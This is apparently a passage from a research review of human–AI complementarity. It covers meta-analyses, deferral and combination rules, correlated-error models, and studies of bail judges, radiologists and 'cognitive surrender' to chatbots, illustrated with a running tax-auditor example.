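An auditor who has worked with the program for a year may know that it handles salaries well but farms badly. Most participants in these experiments had no way to gain such knowledge. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) went back to all 74 papers and recorded what the participants experienced. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so nobody told them the correct answer after each case. Participants received outcome feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers, and none of the papers compared participants who received it with participants who didn't.

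Berger and colleagues then recalculated the results, again comparing them with whichever of the two did better alone. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With feedback | 98 | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
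| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Explanations were associated with a loss when participants never learned whether the AI had been right, and with a gain when they did. An explanation can sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong, so people may need to see outcomes to tell which explanations to believe. Explanations may have made no difference in the original analysis because it combined the two situations.

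The evidence for this is fairly weak. The gain with explanations and feedback comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. It also comes from comparing different experiments, and researchers who provide feedback may differ in other ways, such as choosing tasks that are easier to learn. Berger and colleagues checked each factor from the original meta-analysis in turn, and the direction of the result held, but they say that only experiments that vary the feedback can show that it causes the improvement. However, most papers reported an average over the whole session, including the early cases before anyone had learned anything, so the figures may understate what feedback can do.

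It is also unclear what people would learn when the AI is the better judge. In three studies with suitable data, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Greater agreement raises the combined score, but a person who only learns to accept the AI's answers can at most match it, and would have to learn where it goes wrong to beat it.

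Feedback is also hard to get in many jobs. The tax office might not find out that it passed a fraudulent return until years later, if ever.

### Would a perfect decision-maker have done better?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection to this kind of research in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers should check whether an ideally rational person with the same information could have worked out the best answer before blaming a poor result on human bias. Such a person would need to know what could be true, how common each possibility is, how the AI's output relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score each answer.

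Take an auditor who sees that the program has marked a return as faulty. Let *q* be the probability that a return marked in this way really is faulty, *M* the cost of missing a faulty return and *F* the cost of a false accusation. The best decision is to agree with the program when

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*

If *q* is 0.7 and the two mistakes are equally bad, she should agree. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.9 (with *M* set to 1), so she should overrule the program even though it is probably right. An auditor who doesn't know *q*, or how the office weighs the two mistakes, has to guess. Two sensible auditors could guess differently, and a researcher who counts correct verdicts would classify one of them as irrational.

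A wrong answer can still be a good decision. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes it worthwhile. Given the forecast, the choice was right even though it stayed dry.

They examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to support those conclusions. Berger and colleagues note that some of the studies that fail this standard are also in the 2024 meta-analysis.

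This is a strong objection to the claim that people use AI irrationally. It does much less to undermine the finding that the combination scored lower than the AI, which holds whatever the cause. How much that finding matters in practice depends on whether real workplaces resemble the experiments. An office that only shows its auditors the program's verdict has recreated the experiment's conditions, but one that also tells them how often the program errs, on which returns, and what each kind of mistake costs might do better than the average experiment.

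### Newer meta-analysis, same pattern

Hardly any of the 2020–2023 experiments used the chatbots and other generative AI that people now work with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of human or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This shortfall looks larger than the earlier 0.23, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that it has grown.

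Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether adding a person improved on the AI alone. Those 171 may also be unusual, because researchers who measured the AI alone may have picked tasks they expected it to do well on.

As before, people gained most from AI where it was stronger than they were. Complementarity was greater when people and AI handled different parts of the task, as in the three earlier experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this second finding as an idea to test, since the evidence is modest (*p* = 0.031) given how many factors they examined. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the human alone, but this doesn't show that they help a person working with the AI outperform the AI alone.

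An unusual weakness of the new analysis is that AI agents did nearly all the work, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. They will also keep updating the results as new papers appear. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI from a different company or family check more, but they accept that different models can make the same mistakes. Because peer review takes time and they excluded papers that had not yet passed it, the newest models are probably scarce in the data. It is reassuring, though, that the first analysis found the same pattern in different experiments, using data that people extracted.

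### Tests with stronger language models

Two projects from 2026, with several researchers in common, tried to combine people and AI in ways that would beat a capable language model. Both tested advice and deferral rules, which here means rules for choosing between answers the person and the AI had given separately.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and more than 420 members of the public on questions that covered general knowledge, long documents, difficult science and the detection of deception. On the 952 questions in the final test, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.9% of the time.

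The researchers based their rules on stated confidence. They first used a separate set of questions to measure how often the people and the AI were each right at each confidence level. They then set thresholds, such as a level of AI confidence below which the people's answer was used. The best rules scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952.

The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The rules also had trouble identifying those questions. On the deception questions, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't help determine when to ask a person. The rules used the AI's answer at least 93% of the time.

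Xu and colleagues also tested giving people the AI's advice on the questions where it was least confident. On these, people alone scored 28.4% and the AI scored 37.7%. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, they scored 38.3%, slightly above the AI. But most of the improvement came from people learning the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it had wrong, so they were hardly better at catching its mistakes.

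The study was far too small to distinguish a tiny gain from none. The authors estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 points. Experts might also have corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the science questions than members of the public did.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test on 3,957 items, most of them about overseeing AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a chatbot was lying. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and used the most common answer of three people for each item. These answers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

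The committees and Sonnet had similar accuracy here, but they often made different mistakes. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. A rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%, which is Sonnet's 65.3% plus the 12.7% that only the committees got right. That is a large possible gain, but the researchers chose datasets on which a model had scored below 70% in a preliminary check, and dropped others because AI was already close to perfect. On a task where the AI is right 95% of the time, a person could correct it on at most 5% of items.

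None of the methods came close to 78%. Shi and colleagues tested deferral rules in 260 configurations, which differed in the dataset, how confidence was estimated and the kind of help people had received. Even when they chose the best rule for each configuration after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Some configurations gained and others lost, and no method was consistently ahead.

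Giving people advice had a more worrying effect. In one version, participants saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the item into smaller questions, proposed answers where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person.

| | People unassisted | With Sonnet's three answers | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
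| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

The overall scores barely changed, but people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Without help, they were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. When they saw its three answers, that fell to about 7%. They made up for most of this loss by doing better on items Sonnet had already answered correctly.

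Showing alternatives didn't solve the problem. Participants who picked from the list didn't know which of the three answers Sonnet favoured. When that answer was wrong and one of the other two was right, they found the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about which of two replies people preferred. Gemini's method often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers.

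The smaller questions produced one apparent success, in which people working with Gemini scored about one point higher than either did alone. Gemini's score alone was about 63.4%. It would be risky to rely on this gain because Sonnet alone still scored higher, and differences between the groups could explain a gap of that size. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and did not establish that they had assigned people at random. The same caution applies to the fall in corrections, though it was much larger and appeared with both methods.

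Participants working alone complemented each AI better than a second AI did. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same test items, and a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored 74.9%. Pairing either model with unassisted people raised that ceiling to between 78.1% and 79.1%, because people's errors were less correlated with the model's. For the tax office, an auditor's independent opinion might therefore be more useful than a second program's, even if she and that program are equally accurate. But she would have to form her opinion before seeing the first program's result, and the office would still need a way to tell when to use it.

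## When can a weaker partner improve a stronger one?

An auditor who judges independently can catch some of the program's mistakes, but she will also disagree with it on returns where it is right. Whether she improves on the program depends on how common each kind of disagreement is and how well she can tell the two apart.

### Corrections and spoiled answers

When a task has only two possible answers, such as sound or faulty, and the AI and the person disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *c* be the number of rescue cases, where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and *d* the number of cases where the AI is right and the person is wrong.

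Suppose the shared answer stands whenever the two agree, and the person has the final say when they disagree. If she corrects a share *r* of the rescue cases and spoils a share *s* of the cases in *d*, the number of right answers changes, compared with the AI alone, by

*cr* − *ds*

She improves on the AI only if this is above zero, which means that

*r*/*s* > *d*/*c*

Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the person on 800. If their errors are independent, she is right on 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes (*c* = 80) and wrong on 180 of its 900 correct answers (*d* = 180). Her involvement raises the total only if *r*, the share of those 80 mistakes she corrects, is more than 2.25 times *s*, the share of those 180 correct answers she spoils. If she corrects 60% of the 80 and spoils 20% of the 180, she gains 48 answers and loses 36, for a total of 912. If she spoils 30% instead, she loses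 54 and the total falls to 894.

People and AI may find the same cases hard, which makes their errors correlated. Suppose the person is right on only 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes. Since she still gets 800 cases right overall, she must be wrong on 140 that the AI gets right. The ratio *d*/*c* rises to 3.5. She gained 12 correct answers before but now loses 4, although she still corrects the same share of the AI's mistakes that she gets right (now 40) and spoils the same share of the AI's correct answers that she gets wrong (now 140).

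The AI's score minus the person's always equals *d* − *c*, which is 100 here. So when the AI is stronger, *d*/*c* is above 1, and a person who overrides it at random (*r* = *s*) lowers the score. The ratio rises steeply as the AI improves. In the table, the person's score stays at 800 and the errors are independent.

| AI right, of 1,000 | Rescue cases (*c*) | AI right, person wrong (*d*) | *r*/*s* must exceed | Disagreements in which the person is right |
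|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 80 | 180 | 2.25 | 31% |
| 950 | 40 | 190 | 4.75 | 17% |
| 990 | 8 | 198 | 24.75 | 4% |

In the last row, a person who corrects half of the rescue cases gains four answers, so she improves the total only if she spoils at most three of the 198. Even if she corrected every rescue case and spoiled none of the 198, she would add only eight.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can improve on her own score without any of this skill, just by following the more accurate AI every time.

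Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the same condition differently: when a person overrides the AI, she must be right more than half the time. They prove that, if the AI is stronger and shared answers always stand, this is both necessary and sufficient for complementarity. They also report counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. The AI was stronger in four of them, and the counts give these values:

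| Study | *r*/*s* needed | *r* | *s* | *r*/*s* achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 1.27 | 91% | 84% | 1.08 |
| Heart tracings | 2.08 | 86% | 59% | 1.45 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 2.11 | 85% | 63% | 1.34 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 1.35 | 85% | 66% | 1.29 |

The doctors fell short in all four studies, probably because they kept their wrong answer in most of the cases where the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, the doctors kept their right answer in at least 85% of the rescue cases, so the AI had not discouraged them much. All four studies used a simulated AI, so doctors might behave differently with a real one.

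In the other three studies the doctors were slightly or clearly more accurate than the AI, and the combination beat both. In one of these, on spinal X-rays, the doctors sometimes changed a diagnosis on which they and the AI had agreed, making 16 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. To allow for such changes, Campagner and colleagues give a more general condition, in which *cr* − *ds* must exceed the net loss from them. Here the doctors gained 36 right answers from disagreements and lost 6 from agreements, a net gain of 30.

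### Combining judgments by formula

A formula, rather than the person, can combine the two judgments, using what is known about each judge's accuracy.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person does so 80% of the time. If yes and no are equally common and the two make errors independently, the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1 for the AI and 4 to 1 for the person. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in the AI's favour. A formula that uses only these averages will always choose the AI's answer, so the person's answer never changes the result.

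A person's verdict can outweigh the AI's when the AI is less confident. If the AI is only 60% sure about a case, its verdict carries odds of 1.5 to 1, compared with the person's 4 to 1. Two people who agreed could also outweigh a typical AI verdict, since their combined odds would be 16 to 1, but only if their errors are also independent of each other.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that allows for correlated judgments. Each judge has graded evidence for every possible answer, mixed with random noise, and the noise in one judge's evidence may resemble the noise in the other's. Let *h* and *m* be the strength of the person's and the machine's evidence relative to the noise, and *ρ* the correlation between them. The strength of the best combination is

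√((*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²))

The table applies this to yes-or-no questions on which the AI alone is right 90% of the time and the person 80%.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Best weight on the person's evidence | Combination right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 937 |
| 0.2 | 34% | 921 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 908 |
| 0.66 | 0% | 900 |

A weaker judge should get some positive weight as long as *ρ* is smaller than *h*/*m*, the ratio of the weaker evidence to the stronger. When *ρ* equals that ratio, about 0.66 here, her evidence adds nothing to the AI's. Above it, the best weight is negative, because subtracting her evidence cancels noise that the two share. Software might be able to do this, but an office would probably not ask an auditor for her opinion in order to subtract it.

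To estimate the correlations, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Several image-recognition programs sorted the same photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. In the table, the possible gain at a correlation of 0.4 is only eight answers in 1,000, even though the formula weighs the evidence perfectly.

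Accounting for each judge's confidence made a large difference. On the most distorted photographs, a person and a program together were right 74.8% of the time when the formula used their confidence ratings and each judge's typical mistakes, and 63.6% of the time when it used only their verdicts.

Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" in a different sense. They compare a person and a program working together with two people or two programs, not with the better judge working alone. They found that mixed pairs won only when the person and the program had fairly similar accuracy. This finding can help an office that already uses one program choose between adding an auditor and adding a second program, but it doesn't establish that either would improve on the first program alone.

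### Counting the same evidence twice

Two judges can sometimes justify a decision that neither could justify alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one is consulted and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. A doctor who treats only when disease is more likely than not would therefore need both flags before treating.

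The 83.1% is correct only if the two flags are independent. If the doctor and the AI both reacted to the same shadow on the same scan, the second flag adds little. A doctor who treats it as independent evidence is making an error called correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues model this for estimates of a quantity, such as the tax due on a return. Many small clues bear on the answer, and the person and the AI have each seen some of them. Information overlap, written *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen. If the AI has seen 20 clues and the auditor has seen 9 of them, *λ* is 0.45.

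An ideally rational person would allow for the overlap. Advice could never make her worse, and as long as she knew something the AI didn't, she would also improve on the AI. The person in the model knows how good both sources are but treats them as independent, so she gives the shared clues too much weight. Her average squared error is

1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*. The three terms are the precision of what everyone knew beforehand (*p*), of the person's own clues (*h*) and of the AI's clues (*a*). Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher figure is better. The second part of the formula is the cost of the overlap, which disappears when *λ* is zero.

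This gives two thresholds for the AI's precision. Above the augmentation threshold, (*p* + *h*)(2*λ* − 1), the person does better with advice than without it, so advice always helps when less than half of the AI's clues are familiar. Above the automation threshold, the AI alone does better than the person it advises. Complementarity is possible only between the two thresholds. The table sets *p* and *h* to 1, so an AI with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the person.

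| Overlap (*λ*) | Advice helps the person above | AI alone beats the advised person above | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 1.55 | From 0 to 1.55 |
| 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.10 | From 0.68 to 1.10 |
| 0.85 | 1.40, which the AI can't reach | 0.90 | None |

With an overlap of 0.67, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a somewhat stronger AI that is still weaker than she is improves them, and an AI only slightly better than she is should decide alone. With an overlap of 0.85, she should never take the AI's advice, and whichever of them is the better judge should decide alone.

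Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing at random on the same sources. If so, improving AI eventually crosses the automation threshold wherever there is any overlap. That conclusion depends on bell-shaped errors, a squared-error penalty, and a person who already knows how good the AI is but never learns to allow for shared evidence. New sources of data could also change the overlap. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future research, so a hospital or a tax office can't yet use the model to work out which row of the table it is in.

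### What the theorems guarantee

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide a task into kinds of case on which the person and the AI have different average errors. They assume that the combined error on each kind depends only on the two separate errors and always lies between them. Under these assumptions, a combination can beat the AI only if the person is better than the AI on at least one kind of case.

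A weaker partner that is better at something may still not improve the stronger one. In two of the examples, the cases are split evenly between kind 1 and kind 2, and the person's judgment gets 25% of the weight on kind 1 and 75% on kind 2. Lower figures are better.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate differences: kind 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Moderate differences: kind 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
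| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Large differences: kind 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Large differences: kind 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The person's average error, the AI's average error and the weights are the same in both examples. Only the larger differences produce complementarity, because they allow the weighting to be further from perfect. But on kind 2, the combination has an error of 0.46, while the person alone had 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever complementarity occurs in their model, at least one group does worse than it did with the person alone. If kind 2 were farmers' tax returns, farmers could reasonably object to the combined system even though it is better on average.

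A person may also have to decide whether to use an AI without knowing how good it is at her task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can still be certain of a benefit. In their main model, she knows her own accuracy and how the AI's predictions relate to hers, but not how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. If she can assume that they have a minimum relationship with the truth and that the AI's errors are not positively correlated with hers, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement over her own judgment. This report calls that augmentation, because it doesn't show that she would outperform the AI.

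If the errors may be positively correlated, the guarantee requires

*γ* < *δv*

where *γ* is the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible, *δ* is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variation in her own judgments that is error. The better her judgment, the smaller *v* is and the harder the condition is to meet.

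Byun and Wilder then compared human predictions with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 may overstate how similar the human and model predictions are, because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance make the same error whatever happens. Prompting for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlations to 0.50 on ForecastBench and −0.34 on the experiments. The −0.34 was the only negative correlation from any of their prompts, and even there the cautious rule reduced the squared error by only about 6%.

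The most general negative result concerns fixed rules that turn several judges' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident judge. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that each judge is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They call a rule reliable if it does at least as well as the least accurate judge in every setting. They prove that even this low standard requires a rule to always follow the same judge, except when another judge is completely certain.

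An invented set of 115 tax returns shows how a sensible rule can fail:

| Returns | Program's probability of a fault | Auditor's probability of a fault | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | Faulty |
| 10 | 90% | 33% | Sound |
| 10 | 33% | 90% | Sound |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | Faulty |

Both judges are calibrated. Each gives 100 returns a 90% chance of being faulty, and 90 of them are. Each gives the other 15 a one-in-three chance, and 5 of them are. Alone, each judge gets 100 of the 115 right. But whenever they disagree, the less confident one is right. Following the more confident judge or averaging the two probabilities gets only 90 right.

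An office with records of both judges could notice the pattern and treat every disputed return as sound, which would get 110 right. Knowing each judge's calibration isn't enough to find a good rule, because the rule depends on how the two judges behave together. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. One is for the judges' errors to be independent, which nobody can generally ensure between a person and an AI. The other is to have data on both judges' past answers and the outcomes. The exception for certainty suggests another arrangement, in which one judge decides unless the other spots an obvious mistake. The guarantee then holds only if the second judge is never wrong when certain, so 95% confidence is not enough.

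The theorem is about the worst possible setting, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails or that a rule fitted to good records will fail. For the tax office, it is mainly a reason to collect such records before trusting a rule that merely sounds reasonable.

### Is complementarity worth aiming for?

If the office does find a way to beat its program, it will have achieved complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that this is a yes-or-no measure. One extra right answer in a thousand counts the same as fifty, and the measure leaves out the time, training and monitoring needed to get the improvement. It is also purely relative, so two poor judges can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone.

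They propose subtracting the cost:

net gain = reduction in error − *k* × cost

where *k* is the smallest improvement that an institution requires for each unit of cost. The person who raised the AI's score from 900 to 912 provides an example. If she spends five minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, the 12 extra right answers take about 83 hours, or nearly seven hours each. An office might accept that for large frauds but not for small refunds.

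Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where the extra accuracy isn't worth pursuing. An examiner and a voice-recognition tool compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Both are accurate and they usually agree, so working together improves the result only slightly. Each extra round of checking takes up a scarce expert's time, and she has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. This delays investigations and court hearings. The laboratory does better by relying on validated methods, peer review and clear limits on when to use the tool.

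They reply to the objection by treating complementarity as evidence instead of a target. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A patient can't check a diagnosis made by a doctor working with an AI. But if the two together have a record of outperforming both the doctor alone and the AI alone, that record gives her some reason to accept the diagnosis, alongside evidence about testing, training and monitoring. The record counts for less if the gains were tiny or the model has changed since.

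On this view, a process can be reliable without complementarity. Nobody could improve on an AI that never made a mistake, but following it would be perfectly reliable. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to require complementarity by law. Rescue cases support this advice, because a better AI leaves fewer mistakes for even an excellent reviewer to correct. An office that had to demonstrate complementarity could therefore fail to do so after buying a better program.

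## Why do people so often override the AI in the wrong cases?

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for overriding a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can see that a broken leg will keep him at home.

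An auditor can have this kind of knowledge. Say the program marks a restaurant's return as faulty because its income halved, and she knows that the kitchen burned down in March. She should overrule the program, even if it is more accurate than she is on average, because the fire is missing from its data and outweighs all the data it used. An override is much harder to justify when the program already has the fact or the fact is too weak to outweigh the rest, and people can easily mistake an ordinary detail for a broken leg.

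### How overrides have turned out

Researchers after Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview data, even though interviews can reveal facts that no rule includes and that could justify overriding it.

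Most of these studies compared people with rules, so they don't show what happens when people can override a rule. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) gives more direct evidence from 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. In an early draft, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that the test made new workers stay about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires. The test improved on the managers' unaided choices, but their exceptions reduced the gain. However, length of stay may not be everything a manager wants from a worker.

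*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured overrides by bail judges in a large American city. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention.

A judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct even if she is bad at predicting it, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, they used the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. This required some extrapolation, but several methods gave similar results.

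Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in politics, demographic background and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed this model of themselves, so the information they added was useful. The other judges added mostly noise, since they did worse than the model of themselves.

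In a survey about money bail, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After they heard a case about a serious violent arrest of someone on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it, and misconduct did not detectably change. A shocking case can seem like a good reason to override the algorithm when it isn't. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive, but it supports Meehl's broken-leg argument for a minority of judges and explains why the rest did harm when they had the same freedom to override.

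### Too little trust and too much

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

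*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also used the advice less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

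These findings are compatible. People seem willing to take an algorithm's advice until they see it fail, or until it conflicts with an opinion of their own that they value. Both are likely in a tax office, where an auditor regularly sees the program make mistakes and has years of training behind her own opinion.

People are more likely to over-rely on AI when they have not formed an opinion or are not paying attention. In an experiment at Volvo mentioned in the Straits Times column, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out one's own.

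The researchers tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 238 participants could consult a chatbot about each puzzle, and 121 others worked without one. The researchers had secretly set up the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

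Participants consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They were also more confident on average, at 77% against 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

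The participants' reliance on the chatbot was understandable. The average of 71% and 32% is about 51%, slightly more than people managed alone, and they had little reason to suspect that the researchers had rigged it. An ordinary chatbot would probably have been right more often. It is more worrying that they were so poor at telling the rigged chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the effect, not a complete map of how people use AI.

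Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. With a 30-second limit, participants who got a wrong answer from the chatbot solved the puzzle only 6% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than without the limit.

A recommendation can also affect a decision without changing the decision-maker's opinion of the case. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing what a judge risks by making a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the defendant commits another crime.

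### Radiologists with a stronger AI

A person can trust an AI too little in some cases and too much in others. The best evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw only the X-ray or also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and recommended whether to treat or follow up.

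The researchers used three designs:

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, with 15 different cases under each of the four conditions.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it.

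The AI was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it produced a probability for each condition. It had no access to the clinical history, so the radiologists could have information that it lacked. Before they started, they learned how accurate it had been in earlier research and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16% of them thought afterwards that it was inaccurate.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. In the main analysis, which covers two broad kinds of abnormality, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning it gave a patient with the condition a higher probability than a patient without it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

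Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions. They also took about 4% longer. By contrast, seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

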